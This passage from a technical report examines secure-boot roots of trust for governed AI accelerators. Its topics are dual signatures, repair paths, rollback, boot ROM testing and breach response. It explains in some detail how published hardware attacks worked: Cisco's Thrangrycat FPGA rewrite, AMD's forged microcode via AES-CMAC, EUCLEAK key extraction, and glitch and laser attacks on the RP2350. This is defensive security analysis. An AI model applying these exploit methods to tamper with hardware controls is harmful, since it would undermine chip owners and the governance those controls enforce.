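A new key doesn't help if the signature algorithm itself is broken. OpenTitan and Caliptra prepare for this by requiring two signatures on the same firmware, each made with a different algorithm, so an attacker has to forge both. If the chip accepted either one, adding a second algorithm would make the chip less secure, because an attacker could forge whichever signature was easier.

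Unlike the other provisions, this one works without anyone applying a repair. If a quantum computer broke elliptic-curve signatures, the post-quantum check would still reject forged firmware, and the elliptic-curve check would do the same if a mathematician found a flaw in the post-quantum scheme. The manufacturer could use the extra time to design new chips, but the old ones would depend on the remaining algorithm and have no protection if it also failed.

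The current draft of OpenTitan's secure boot specification replaces SLH-DSA with ML-DSA-87, which brings the post-quantum check into line with the NSA's rules. A chip's mask ROM determines which signature scheme the chip can check, so a chip made with the older code can't switch to ML-DSA-87.

Caliptra's boot ROM can check either an ML-DSA or an LMS signature alongside its elliptic-curve signature, and two fuse bits select which. A manufacturer that lost confidence in ML-DSA could move new chips to LMS without a new mask. Switching a chip that has already shipped would be harder, because the key hash in its fuses covers the old keys. The chip would need room for another hash and a trusted way to select it.

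The second algorithm also adds permanent code and much larger inputs. In Caliptra, an elliptic-curve public key and its signature are 96 bytes each, while an ML-DSA-87 public key is 2,592 bytes and its signature is 4,627 bytes. For a chip that will be in use into the 2030s, the added risk of a coding mistake is probably worth accepting, because a broken algorithm would affect every chip at once.

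### A security chip that can be replaced

A designer could also put the root of trust in a separate, replaceable security chip that starts the accelerator. A technician could then fix even a flaw in that chip's boot ROM by swapping the chip. This would cost much less than replacing the accelerator, although someone would have to visit every machine.

The owner of a governed AI chip can open the machine and replace or remove the security chip. If the accelerator would still start, the owner could bypass the rules. The accelerator therefore has to check that the security chip is genuine before doing any useful work, and this check needs permanent code and a trusted key in the accelerator itself.

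That permanent part can be small. The accelerator could send the security chip a random number and verify a signed answer, which requires no USB driver or firmware package processing. But the accelerator also has to accept replacement security chips and reject the faulty ones, or the owner could keep a faulty chip and reinstall it later. The accelerator could record the oldest acceptable version in its fuses, but someone would have to authorize each change to that record.

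The connection between the two chips also has to resist tampering. If the accelerator checked the security chip only at startup, an owner could let the genuine chip answer, then disconnect it or change later messages. Repeated checks would make this harder. A root of trust inside the accelerator would leave the owner no exposed wires to tap, but its boot ROM could not be replaced without replacing the accelerator.

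### Choosing what to fix for life

| Provision | What it can repair | What it cannot repair | When it works | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting fuse | A faulty feature, by turning it off or using an alternative | A feature the chip cannot do without | Factory, or field if the fuse is still writable | Manufacturer |
| Unsigned fuse patch, as in the Tegra X1 | A few small errors | The code that loads the first patch | Factory | Manufacturer |
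| Replaceable first stage | Errors in that stage and later ones | The boot ROM | Field | Creator in OpenTitan, manufacturer and owner in Caliptra |
| Section locked by a hash | Errors in the section on new chips | The same errors on shipped chips | Factory | Manufacturer |
| Signed fuse patch, as OpenTitan proposes | Up to 32 places in the second ROM | The base ROM | Factory, and field in rare cases | Holder of the Creator's signing key |
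| Spare key slot | Loss or theft of one signing key | Coding errors and broken algorithms | Factory, and field if revocation arrives before the attacker | Manufacturer |
| Second required algorithm | Failure of one algorithm | Failure of both | Already active | Nobody |
| Replaceable security chip | Any flaw in that chip | The accelerator's own boot ROM | Field | Technician, with a chip the accelerator accepts |

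Every way of changing the code or keys of a shipped chip depends on a permanent check that accepts or rejects the change. The designer therefore has to fix for life the code that performs this check, the keys or hashes it uses, and everything that runs before the check. The manufacturer should be able to replace almost everything else, and code that handles external communication should run after the patches load wherever possible.

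The code that measures firmware for attestation is an exception. A chip can work with a replaceable version, but whoever can replace it can also make the chip misreport its firmware. If verifiers need to detect misuse of the signing key, the designer should make the measuring code permanent too, and keep it short enough to check thoroughly before the factory burns its hash.

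## How a repair path lets attackers in

Cisco and AMD both sold hardware whose security they could fix after delivery, and in both cases researchers found that outsiders could change it too. Yubico, which makes security keys for logging in to accounts, avoided that danger by not allowing updates, but then could not fix a flaw in keys it had already sold.

### Cisco's reprogrammable root of trust

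In 2013 Cisco introduced the Trust Anchor module, a root of trust for its network equipment. In many products it is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that configures its circuits from a file it loads at every start. An FPGA suits a company with many products because engineers can adapt the same security design to each one.

Researchers at the security company Red Balloon disclosed a flaw in this design in May 2019. They named it Thrangrycat, and its official number is CVE-2019-1649. Kataria, Housley and colleagues, in *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, describe how one affected router, the ASR 1001-X, starts:

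1. The FPGA loads its configuration from an ordinary flash chip.
2. It gives the main processor a small starting program, which is part of that configuration.
3. It checks the bootloader. If the check fails, it resets the processor after about 100 seconds.
4. The bootloader checks and starts the operating system.

The FPGA could not authenticate its configuration, and the router's operating system included an update tool that would install any configuration the FPGA could load. Anyone with full administrator rights on the underlying Linux system could therefore replace the root of trust.

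An attacker still had to know what to change, and an FPGA configuration describes thousands of logic cells in an undocumented format. The researchers avoided most of that work by studying only the chip's pins, since the FPGA can affect the rest of the router only through them. Chips in this family have between 150 and 550 pins. The researchers changed 15 bytes to stop the FPGA from resetting the processor, so it could still detect a modified bootloader but could do nothing about it. They also had to correct the checksums, but anyone can recalculate these because they are designed to catch accidental damage.

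The boot ROM attacks on the Switch and the iPhone needed a cable and had to run again after each restart. With Thrangrycat, an attacker could install the altered configuration through software, and it stayed in flash across restarts. The researchers had also found a flaw in the router's web interface that let a logged-in user run commands with full rights. CERT-EU's *Thrangrycat* (2019) warned that the two flaws together might allow an attack from a remote network. Red Balloon Security's *THRANGRYCAT* (2019) points out that the altered configuration could also lock out future updates, including Cisco's repair.

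Cisco (2019) listed more than 100 affected products, including routers, switches and firewalls. SC Media's *‘Thrangrycat’ flaw in millions of Cisco devices could enable ‘Secure Boot’ bypass* put the number of devices in the millions. An attacker would probably have needed a different exploit for each hardware platform, and Cisco knew of no malicious use. According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, Cisco disputed that the flaw affected the Trust Anchor itself. Cisco's advisory places the error in the code that manages FPGA updates. The distinction matters little to a router's owner, because an attacker who controls the configuration can defeat secure boot either way.

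Cisco closed the gap in access control with software updates. It had no workaround in the meantime, and it did not expect to release some of the updates until December 2019 or later. Most of the updates reprogrammed a component that the device needs to run, so a failed update could require replacing the hardware.

After the update, the FPGA still could not authenticate its configuration, so another bypass of the access control would expose it again. Kataria and colleagues wrote that a proper fix required new hardware and recommended a verifiably immutable root of trust.

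### How AMD's processors accepted forged repairs

Cisco's update tool had no signature check. AMD's processors had one, but it used the wrong kind of function.

A processor carries out some of its instructions by running small internal programs called microcode. AMD builds the original microcode into ROM and corrects it with signed patches, which the processor reloads after every restart. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) showed that AMD's older K8 and K10 processors accepted malicious patches, but described the protection on newer ones as cryptographically strong. In September 2024, Google researchers reported to AMD that they could forge patches for the newer processors too. They called the flaw EntrySign, and AMD tracks its effect on confidential computing as CVE-2024-56161.

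Each patch comes with a public key and a signature. The processor hashes the key to confirm that it is AMD's, then hashes the contents of the patch and checks the signature against that hash. Both steps are safe only if nobody can find a different input with the same hash. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the researchers, who attribute the flaw to AMD's use of a function called AES-CMAC for both hashes.

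AES-CMAC is a message authentication code, which lets two parties who share a secret key detect whether an outsider has changed a message. It does not protect against someone who has the key. The function processes a message in 16-byte blocks, combining each block with the previous result and encrypting the combination. Anyone with the key can compute these intermediate results, so they can write a different message and include one block that returns the calculation to its value in the original. A proper hash function has no key and does not allow this.

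Every processor needs the key to check a patch, so the key had the same weakness as the secret shared by the Siemens controllers. The researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key from a NIST publication about CMAC, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. A random key would have delayed the attack, but the design would still have failed once somebody extracted the key from one processor.

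With the key, the researchers made new public keys that had the same hash as AMD's, and patches that matched the signature on a genuine patch. They did not have to break RSA or steal AMD's signing key. *EntrySign* (spq, 2025), a talk by one of the Google team, states that the attack can change how instructions behave on all AMD processors from Zen to Zen 5.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, which on an ordinary computer already give control of nearly everything. The flaw matters more for SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential computing feature for virtual machines, because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect them from the server's operator, who has administrator rights.

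### Repairing the check itself

AMD replaced AES-CMAC with a secure hash function in the code that validates patches. The corrected code had to be in place before an attacker could load a forged patch, so AMD updated the firmware of its chips' separate security processor, which starts before the main cores, to install the correction first.

This worked because code that ran before the faulty check could authenticate the new check and install it. If AMD had made the same mistake in the security processor's boot ROM, no earlier code could have corrected it.

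The repair still took a long time to reach owners. AMD sent it to manufacturers on December 17, 2024, 83 days after Google's report, and they had to build it into BIOS updates for their own machines. In January, Asus mentioned the fix on a download page. AMD and Google did not announce the flaw until February 3, 2025, and Google held back the details for another month.

According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), an operating system update cannot fully fix machines that still have an old BIOS. These machines still accept forged microcode patches, but they cannot load genuine ones newer than the October 27, 2025 release, because AMD now signs patches in a format that the old check does not recognize.

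An operator who wants to exploit the flaw could choose not to update the BIOS. Customers can detect this because AMD's attestation report shows whether the server has the fix. The operator can still decline to install it, but customers can refuse to send data to a server without it.

### Yubico's ban on updates

Yubico's security keys hold secret signing keys that prove their owner's identity at login. Yubico's *Firmware Overview* states that nobody can alter or update the firmware once Yubico has programmed the device.

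After researchers showed how an attacker could replace the firmware of an ordinary USB device with a malicious version, Yubico (2014) replied that most of its products had no update mechanism to attack. The exception was the YubiKey NEO, which could accept firmware signed by Yubico, though the company did not support using this feature. Yubico also thought the biggest problem with updatable firmware was probably an update that fails partway and leaves the device unusable.

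Ten years later, Yubico could not repair a flaw in its keys because of this policy. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described an attack on the YubiKey 5 series, which used a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon. The time the library took to make an elliptic-curve signature depended slightly on a secret number. By measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions, an attacker could work out the signing key and clone the device. A reader comment on Schneier on Security's *yubikey side channel attack* (2024) quotes an estimate that the flaw was more than 14 years old and had gone through about 80 certification evaluations.

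The attack is difficult to use. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated it moderate because the attacker needs the physical device, specialized equipment and knowledge of the accounts to target. *Some thoughts on the YubiKey EUCLEAK Vulnerability* gives a second-hand figure of about $11,000 for the equipment and says the attacker has to open the plastic case. These obstacles would not stop a capable laboratory. The security firm NCC Group reports in *adventures in em side channel attacks* that it repeated the attack within two weeks.

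Yubico had already switched to its own library in firmware 5.7, released in May 2024, but keys with older firmware will always be vulnerable. In *Firmware upgrade* (2009), Yubico had promised free replacements for any serious bug. In 2024 it told heise online (*Yubikey cloning attack*) that it would consider replacements case by case, and that owners could avoid the problem by keeping their keys in their possession. It still regarded the ban on updates as "the best way to maximize the security of the keys".

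A signed update could probably have fixed EUCLEAK safely. The flaw leaks a secret the device uses to make signatures. Checking an update requires only a public key, so attackers could not have used EUCLEAK to forge an update. But Yubico would have had to protect an update mechanism and its signing key for the product's whole life in order to fix a flaw that few attackers can exploit.

The policy is defensible for a cheap device whose owner wants it to stay secure, such as a security key. The owner can keep the key away from attackers and cancel it if it is lost, but neither precaution works when the owner is the attacker.

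### When someone steals or commandeers the signing key

Even a perfect signature check can confirm only that somebody used the signing key, not that the manufacturer wanted the release. A company that never plans to update a product could destroy the key after signing the final firmware, but one that offers repairs has to keep the key usable for as long as it supports the chips.

Manufacturers usually protect a signing key by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures but does not release the key, and by requiring several employees to approve each use. This makes the key hard to copy, but an intruder who takes over the approval process can still get a genuine signature on malicious firmware. If the manufacturer later revokes the key, an owner who refuses the revocation can still run that firmware.

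A government could also order the manufacturer to sign code, or put pressure on the employees who approve releases. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* names intelligence agencies as a possible source of malicious microcode and notes that even experts cannot inspect the updates for current processors. Security modules and approval rules offer no protection against this, because the people who follow them are under pressure.

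One defense is to require another signature from an organization in a different country. A government would then have to coerce both organizations or persuade the other country to cooperate. But either organization, or its government, can then block an urgent repair.

The manufacturer can also publish the hash of every release in a public log, and verifiers can reject attestations for firmware that is not in it. A malicious release for a few chips would then have to appear in the log or fail attestation. This matters because some designs, including OpenTitan's, let the signer restrict a release to particular chips, so most owners would never receive the malicious version. However, the log shows only that a release exists. To judge what the release does, outsiders also need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the published firmware.

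### Old firmware with a valid signature

A firmware signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the firmware. If a chip accepts any version with a valid signature, an attacker can reinstall an old version and exploit a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed.

*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) reported that AMD fixed faulty firmware for the security processor in its first generation of EPYC server chips, but signed the new version with the same key as the old one and did not revoke that key. The chips therefore still accepted the faulty version. The key for signing attestations also stayed the same across firmware versions, so an attacker could install old firmware, extract the key and claim to be running the latest release.

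From the third generation, called Milan, AMD tied the attestation key to the firmware version. The boot ROM starts from a secret seed in the fuses and hashes it repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. Leaving out some details, firmware version *v* receives the result of 255 − *v* hashes:

- version 10 receives the seed after 245 hashes
- version 20 receives the seed after 235 hashes

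Hashing the value for version 20 ten times gives the value for version 10. Going from version 10's value to version 20's would require reversing the hash, which is infeasible, so an attacker who reinstalls version 10 should be unable to impersonate version 20.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke this protection on Milan using software alone. The chip still accepts old signed firmware, which they used to exploit a boot ROM flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 but could not remove. AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold the seed but not writes to them, which let the researchers recover the seed. They could then forge attestations for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released.

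The usual defense is to store a minimum version number in the chip's fuses. After each important repair the chip burns another fuse, and the boot ROM then rejects older firmware. This would have kept Milan from starting the old firmware. But the minimum rises only on chips that receive the repair, so an owner who never installs it can keep running the old version. The fuses can also run out, and if the new version has a serious fault, nobody can go back to the previous one.

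### Updates that disable chips

A manufacturer can also do damage by unknowingly signing a faulty update. The standard precaution is to keep two copies of the firmware. Cisco's ASR 1001-X, for example, writes a new bootloader to a spare flash chip and validates it before copying it over the old one. After three failed attempts, it starts the original version.

Validation protects the router against a damaged or incomplete update file. A bad release that is intact and correctly signed will still pass, and the router will copy it over the version that worked. Manufacturers therefore try an update on a few devices before sending it to the rest, though this delays urgent repairs and can miss faults that appear only after weeks of use.

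Keeping a working copy of the old firmware also conflicts with blocking old versions. A chip that raises its minimum version immediately may have nothing to fall back on if the new firmware fails, but waiting gives attackers more time to use the old flaw. A reasonable compromise is to raise the minimum only after the new firmware has started and passed its tests.

### When a repair path is not worth having

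A designer can compare the risks roughly with three estimates:

- *p*, the chance that the code has a serious flaw
- *r*, the share of chips that would get the repair before an attacker reached them
- *q*, the chance that someone breaks or misuses the repair path

If a flaw and a compromised repair path would do equal harm, the path reduces overall risk only when *p* × *r* is greater than *q*. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

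| Code and owners | *p* | *r* | *p* × *r* | *q* | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB driver, owners who want repairs | 20% | 80% | 16% | 5% | Yes |
| USB driver, owners who refuse repairs | 20% | 10% | 2% | 5% | No |
| Short, thoroughly checked routine, owners who want repairs | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 5% | No |

An unpatched boot ROM flaw and a compromised repair path rarely do equal harm. Exploiting boot ROM flaws like those in the Switch and the iPhone requires physical access to each device, while a compromised update system may reach every chip over a network. In that case, the designer should require *p* × *r* to exceed *q* by a wide margin. A repair path with no signature check, like Cisco's, is not worth having if attackers can get administrator rights.

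Hostile owners are the hardest case, because they can refuse genuine repairs and still install forged ones. The manufacturer can raise *r* by making the chip stop working until the owner installs the repair, or by having verifiers reject unrepaired chips. If it can do neither, a repair path for the code that restrains the owner will probably help the owner more than the manufacturer.

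## Testing a boot ROM before it is made

Until the masks are final, a manufacturer can correct a boot ROM like any other program. It can prove that the code is free of certain errors, simulate glitches, and pay outsiders to attack test chips. Each method would have caught some of the mistakes that compromised earlier chips and missed others. Many of those mistakes were in the code for recovery mode, so a review should start there.

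### Recovery mode as the usual way in

The attacks on the Tegra X1 and X2 and both attacks on Apple's boot ROM came through USB recovery mode. At the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2026, Kozlov and Anufrienko of Kaspersky described a flaw in seven series of Qualcomm chips that can be attacked through the same route (*Qualcomm BootROM*, 2026). These chips are used in products including budget smartphones, car control units and banking terminals (Kaspersky, *Qualcomm vulnerability*, 2026).

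Qualcomm's recovery mode uses Sahara, a protocol in the boot ROM. A connected computer sends a signed repair program in chunks, and the boot ROM checks where each part should go in memory. The programmers confused "and" with "or" when they joined the conditions in this check. If the stated length was more than 61,438 bytes (0xEFFE), the boot ROM skipped the checks on the address. An attacker could then write any data to any address and take control without a valid signature. Tests with genuine repair programs would not have revealed the error, because it appears only when the length is too large.

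Researchers may have found so many recovery-mode flaws partly because anyone with a cable can reach this code. Other flaws, such as those in the Xbox One and AMD chips, did not involve USB. But attackers also tend to choose code that is easy to reach, so recovery code deserves more scrutiny than its size suggests.

The safest option is to leave recovery code out of the boot ROM. If an AI accelerator starts from a separate flash chip and both stored copies of the firmware are damaged, a technician can rewrite the flash chip with a flash programmer. The boot ROM then needs no USB driver, and it checks the new firmware's signature at the next start as usual. If the designer needs a recovery mode, it should accept only short, fixed-size messages.

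### What SPARK proves

A mathematical proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, including those that tests miss. Nvidia writes some of its security firmware in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for such proofs. The programmer adds contracts, which specify what each routine requires and guarantees. A tool then tries to prove that the code meets its contracts and can never cause a run-time error, such as writing past the end of an array.

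Suppose a routine copies *n* bytes into a 4,096-byte buffer, and a connected computer chooses *n*. The tool has to prove that *n* ≤ 4,096 whenever the copy runs. A USB length field can hold much larger values, so the proof fails until the programmer adds a limit. The failed proof would have exposed the error in the Tegra X1.

*NVIDIA*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, describes how Nvidia adopted the SPARK language. In a three-month trial in late 2018, a small team converted nearly all of two programs from C. One of them was a root of trust for several other security processors. By the second quarter of 2022, Nvidia had gone from five trained developers to more than fifty and was using SPARK for parts of its boot ROMs.

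James Xu, a senior manager for GPU software security at Nvidia, had expected development in SPARK to take twice as long as in C, but he found the delay minor when teams used SPARK for small, isolated pieces of code. He estimated that about 70 percent of common published vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK. AdaCore has an interest in reporting good results, but a boot ROM is the kind of small, isolated program Xu described.

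A boot ROM could be proved free of run-time errors and still accept every signature. To rule this out, the programmer has to write a contract requiring a valid signature before the next stage starts, and prove that the code meets it. Nvidia proves such functional properties only for some of its code.

The table applies SPARK's guarantees to flaws that attackers have used.

| Flaw | Would a proof have caught it? | Reason |
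|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1 | Yes | The copy could run past the end of its buffer |
| checkm8 | Probably | SPARK's rules for safe pointers restrict leftover copies of an address |
| Qualcomm Sahara | Yes, if a contract gave the permitted addresses | The code reached the write without checking the address |
| usbliter8 | No, unless the proof modeled the USB controller's error | Hardware wrote the data, not the program |
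| Xbox One | No | A glitch made the processor depart from the code |

### A weakness outside the proof

To see how well this worked, Nvidia had Zabrocki and Matrosov attack firmware that it had written in SPARK and proved free of run-time errors. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) summarizes their talk about it at DEF CON 29, a hacker conference. They could not find a way in through the software, so they turned to RISC-V, the published instruction set that the processor follows.

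The weakness was in a register called MTVEC, which holds the address the processor jumps to when an error occurs. According to MITRE's *CVE-2021-1104*, the RISC-V manual did not define what the register contains at power-on. Firmware normally sets it early, but if an attacker causes an error before then, the processor jumps to whatever address the register holds, where the attacker may be able to place code. Matrosov used a glitch to exploit this on an Nvidia chip.

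The SPARK tool could not have found this problem, because its proofs assume that the processor behaves as expected. Moy, who works on SPARK at AdaCore, notes that the tool also does not check whether a program runs out of memory, meets its deadlines or withstands physical disturbance. The exercise is still good evidence for SPARK, since skilled attackers had to attack the chip instead of the software, but it was only one exercise on one company's firmware.

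Nvidia also has a lot of other code to protect. According to DEF CON's *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025), each Nvidia chipset contains 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, and total shipments passed one billion cores in 2024. Bristol, also of AdaCore, writes that Nvidia uses SPARK for selected firmware components on these cores, alongside hardware defenses and testing. An auditor should therefore ask which parts of a boot ROM the proof covers, and not assume that "formally verified" describes the whole chip.

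### Simulating glitches

Engineers can also look for glitch weaknesses before a chip exists. They run the compiled boot ROM in a simulator, skip one instruction, and check whether the simulated chip starts unsigned code. They then repeat the test for each of the remaining instructions.

The RP2350, a low-cost processor from Raspberry Pi, has a 32-kilobyte boot ROM, according to IOActive (2025). If every instruction took up two bytes, there would be at most:

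32,768 ÷ 2 = 16,384 instructions to skip

16,384 × 16,383 ÷ 2 = 134,209,536 pairs to skip

Simulating all the pairs would take about 37 hours at an illustrative rate of 1,000 simulations per second. Loops add to the total, because a glitch can hit the same instruction on any pass, but a manufacturer can easily run the extra simulations.

Skipped instructions are only one effect of a glitch. *CRAFT* (2025) argues that most research focuses on such effects and pays too little attention to their causes in the instruction set, the processor design and the physical circuits. It analyzed a RISC-V processor design in simulation, then used the results to guide a real attack that disturbed the processor's clock. A manufacturer could do the same with a prototype and use the differences between the simulation and the real attack to improve the simulation.

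### Paying people to break the RP2350

Raspberry Pi released the RP2350 in August 2024 with signed boot, glitch detectors and a circuit that adds random delays and repeated checks. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the company also published the boot ROM's code. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's fuse memory within a month.

Nobody succeeded in that month. Raspberry Pi doubled the prize, extended the deadline to the end of the year, and then received four valid attacks. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company paid all four winners in full, $80,000 in total. Hextree, a security company Raspberry Pi had hired separately, found a fifth attack, and all five require physical access.

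| Who | Method | Result | Fixed in the revised chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Cutting power to the fuse memory during a read | The chip turned debugging back on | Yes |
| Marius Muench | One voltage glitch | A USB reboot command started unsigned code | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | One laser pulse | The chip checked one program and ran another | Yes |
| IOActive | Imaging with an ion beam | The team read stored bits in combined pairs | No |
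| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | The USB bootloader could read fuses that should have been locked | Yes |

Cullen's attack exploited one of the chip's safety checks. When the chip reads its security settings, it also reads a known value, 0x333333, to confirm that the power is steady. Cullen cut the power just after one of these reads. The memory kept returning 0x333333, and the chip accepted it as its settings. Two bits of that value happened to switch the chip to its other type of processor core and leave debugging on. If the designers had chosen a check value that meant "locked" when read as a setting, the same fault would have been much less useful to an attacker.

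Kozlov and Anufrienko found a similar weakness in Qualcomm's chips. After someone resets the clock of the circuit that holds the fuse values, it returns the last value it read in place of all the others. On both chips the fuses held the correct values, so a reviewer who checked only those values would have found nothing wrong.

In Muench's attack, the routine that received the reboot command had defenses against glitches, but it called a shared routine that did not check whether the request was valid. A glitch in the shared routine could select a type of reboot that starts code without checking it. Raspberry Pi attributes the weakness to how the compiler happened to arrange the instructions, so reviewing the source code alone would probably not have revealed it.

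Unlike the Xbox One attack, the challenge also tested glitch detectors. The RP2350's detectors caught many voltage glitches at their highest setting, but Hextree found that enough got through to make an attack feasible. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the detectors missed attacks. Raspberry Pi had calibrated them for a 150 MHz clock, but the USB bootloader runs on a slower one. The detectors also measure only certain places on the chip, so they can miss an electromagnetic pulse that disturbs a different place. Raspberry Pi lowered its estimate of how well the detectors work.

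Two of the five attacks went through the USB bootloader, but neither relied on a missing length check or other ordinary coding error there. Muench and colleagues list the "dangers of complicated boot paths" among their lessons. Owners can burn fuses to disable the bootloader's USB interfaces, but they can then no longer update the firmware over USB.

### The corrected chip and the next attack

Almost a year after the original chip, Raspberry Pi released a revision called A4 that fixed four of the five weaknesses. The company stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the revision changed only the wiring layers, including those that hold the boot ROM. A designer who stores the ROM's data in the wiring can therefore correct it without replacing the transistor masks, which makes a revision cheaper.

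By then the company had sold more than half a million boards with the RP2350. Their buyers got no benefit from the new ROM, because the challenge had started when the chip went on sale. A maker of AI chips should run such a challenge on test chips instead and leave time for a respin before volume production.

In September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security team at the cryptocurrency hardware wallet maker Ledger, broke the A4 as well. Its paper, *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026), describes an attack that bypasses a fuse meant to disable debugging permanently. The chip also has a register that lets trusted software override the fuse. The team located the register by recording the faint light that working transistors give off, then used a laser to set two of its bits.

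The fuse settings have redundant copies, so an attacker would have to corrupt several at once, but two bits in the register were enough to undo that protection. The datasheet documented the override, so a reviewer could have found it by listing everything that can cancel a permanent lock. Qualcomm's modem processor had a similar problem. Its boot ROM checks signatures, but Kozlov and Anufrienko found a register, accessible from another processor on the chip, that makes the ROM skip the check.

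Ledger used about $250,000 worth of laboratory equipment, more than twelve times the prize in Raspberry Pi's challenge. That cost would deter most people who want to attack a cheap microcontroller, but it is small for the owner of a data center full of governed AI chips. The owner would still have to open each chip's package.

A challenge that nobody wins is weak evidence of security. The first RP2350 challenge had no winners after one month but four after about five months. In July 2025, Raspberry Pi started another challenge, for attacks that recover an encryption key from the chip's power use. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reported no winner after almost six months, so the company removed some of the defenses and extended the deadline to October 31, 2026. One reader commented that the $20,000 prize was too low to attract capable people. The manufacturer of a governed AI chip should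 base its prizes and laboratory budgets on what a break would be worth to an owner, not on what the chip costs.

### Open code and certification

OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their boot ROM code so outsiders can examine it before a manufacturer builds it into a chip, though publication does not guarantee that anyone will. The RP2350's code was public from the start, but the prize gave people a reason to spend months on it. Muench said his attack took several months and involved many dead ends.

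GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, has proposed an open-source chip design that would be compatible with security certification by default. A certificate can confirm that a laboratory followed an agreed procedure, but evaluators can still miss flaws, as they reportedly did many times with the one in Yubico's keys. An auditor should therefore read the report to learn which attacks the laboratory tried and how long it spent on them.

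### AI systems that look for flaws

A boot ROM suits AI-assisted bug hunting because it is small. A model can examine every function many times, and its operators can check each suspected flaw in a simulator.

AI models found flaws in cryptography in 2026, and a manufacturer should expect new models to find mistakes in its code that its own reviewers missed. However, the cryptography findings don't show how reliably a model would notice a missing length check in firmware.

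The manufacturer can search a boot ROM for flaws only with the AI models that exist when it finalizes the masks, while attackers can also use any model released later. If a company finalized a boot ROM in 2026 and customers used the chip until 2033, attackers could extract a copy from a chip and eventually search it with models seven years newer.

A search that finds nothing therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve, whereas a correct proof that no input can overflow a buffer remains valid as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. This is a reason to keep permanent code small enough to prove, and to use AI mainly to check what the proof leaves out, such as its assumptions about hardware and the wording of its contracts. The manufacturer should also repeat the search with each major new model for as long as it makes the chip. If it finds a flaw, it can burn a fuse patch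 into the chips it has not yet shipped.

### A checklist before manufacture

An auditor should ask for evidence on each of these points while the masks can still change:

1. List every message the boot ROM reads from outside before it has verified a signature. For each one, the designer should explain why the chip needs it and whether a fuse can turn it off.
2. Find out whether the recovery mode could move to the first updatable stage or disappear. If it stays, confirm that any fuse patches load before it starts.
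3. Read the contracts behind any formal proof, along with the list of code and hardware the proof does not cover. At least one contract should say that nothing runs without a valid signature.
4. Send malformed data to every circuit that can write to memory on its own, and check that the hardware limits where it can write from the moment of power-on.
5. Check that every register has a defined value at power-on, especially those that control what happens after an error.
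6. List every register, fuse and command that can override a permanent lock. Each override needs protection at least as strong as the lock.
7. Interrupt the power and clock of the fuse memory during reads. The chip should stop or start in its most restricted state.
8. Simulate single and double glitches on the compiled code, not the source, and repeat the work if the compiler or its settings change.
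9. Test glitch detectors at every clock speed the boot ROM uses, and with lasers and electromagnetic pulses as well as voltage drops.
10. Give test chips, source code and enough money to at least two outside laboratories. Their contracts should allow them to report unfixed flaws to the auditor directly.
11. Search the code with the best AI models available and keep the results, so that later searches can concentrate on what has changed.
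12. Read the boot ROM out of a finished test chip and compare it, bit by bit, with the version that everyone reviewed.

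## What to do when a shipped root of trust is broken

A boot ROM that passed every test may still prove flawed after the chips ship. The manufacturer then has to classify the break, contain it, correct the chips it is still making, and decide which delivered chips to replace. It should start on the production fix as soon as someone confirms the flaw, because every week of delay adds vulnerable chips.

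### Classify the break

The response depends on whether the attacker has to touch the device, whether a restart removes the attacker's control, which secrets the attacker can copy, and whether breaking one chip helps with the next. Four of the earlier cases compare as follows:

| Break | Access needed | After a restart | Secrets exposed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch | USB cable | Attacker's program is gone | All keys on the chip | Every chip made before the fix, one at a time |
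| Cisco Thrangrycat | Administrator rights, possibly over a network | Attacker keeps control | None reported | More than 100 products, probably with an exploit for each platform |
| AMD Milan | Administrator control of the server | Can be permanent | Seed of the attestation keys | One chip at a time |
| YubiKey 5 | The device and laboratory equipment | A cloned key keeps working | Signing key | One device at a time |

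Whether the flaw exposed secrets usually matters most, because restarting the chip does not remove copies that attackers have already made. Extraction often leaves no trace, so the manufacturer should assume that attackers have every secret the compromised code could read.

Some of the damage on Milan can also be permanent. Shen and Qin found two ways to recover the seed, and one of them burns the attacker's public key into the chip's fuses.

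An attack may work on every chip of a model but extract a secret that is valid for only one of them. Each Milan processor has its own seed, so an attacker has to repeat the work on each server. The Siemens controllers, by contrast, all held the same secret, so extracting it once compromised the whole model.

### Contain it

The quickest measure is to close the route the attacker uses. Cisco did this by disabling recovery mode on its Tegra X1 products. The Milan attack starts by rewriting the flash chip that holds the firmware. Shen and Qin did this through the server's remote management controller, and a server operator can restrict who may use that controller.

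Such steps protect willing owners from outsiders. If the owner is the attacker, the people who deal with the owner have to contain the damage. Verifiers should stop accepting attestation from affected chips, the manufacturer should revoke the chips' certificates, and online services should refuse connections from them.

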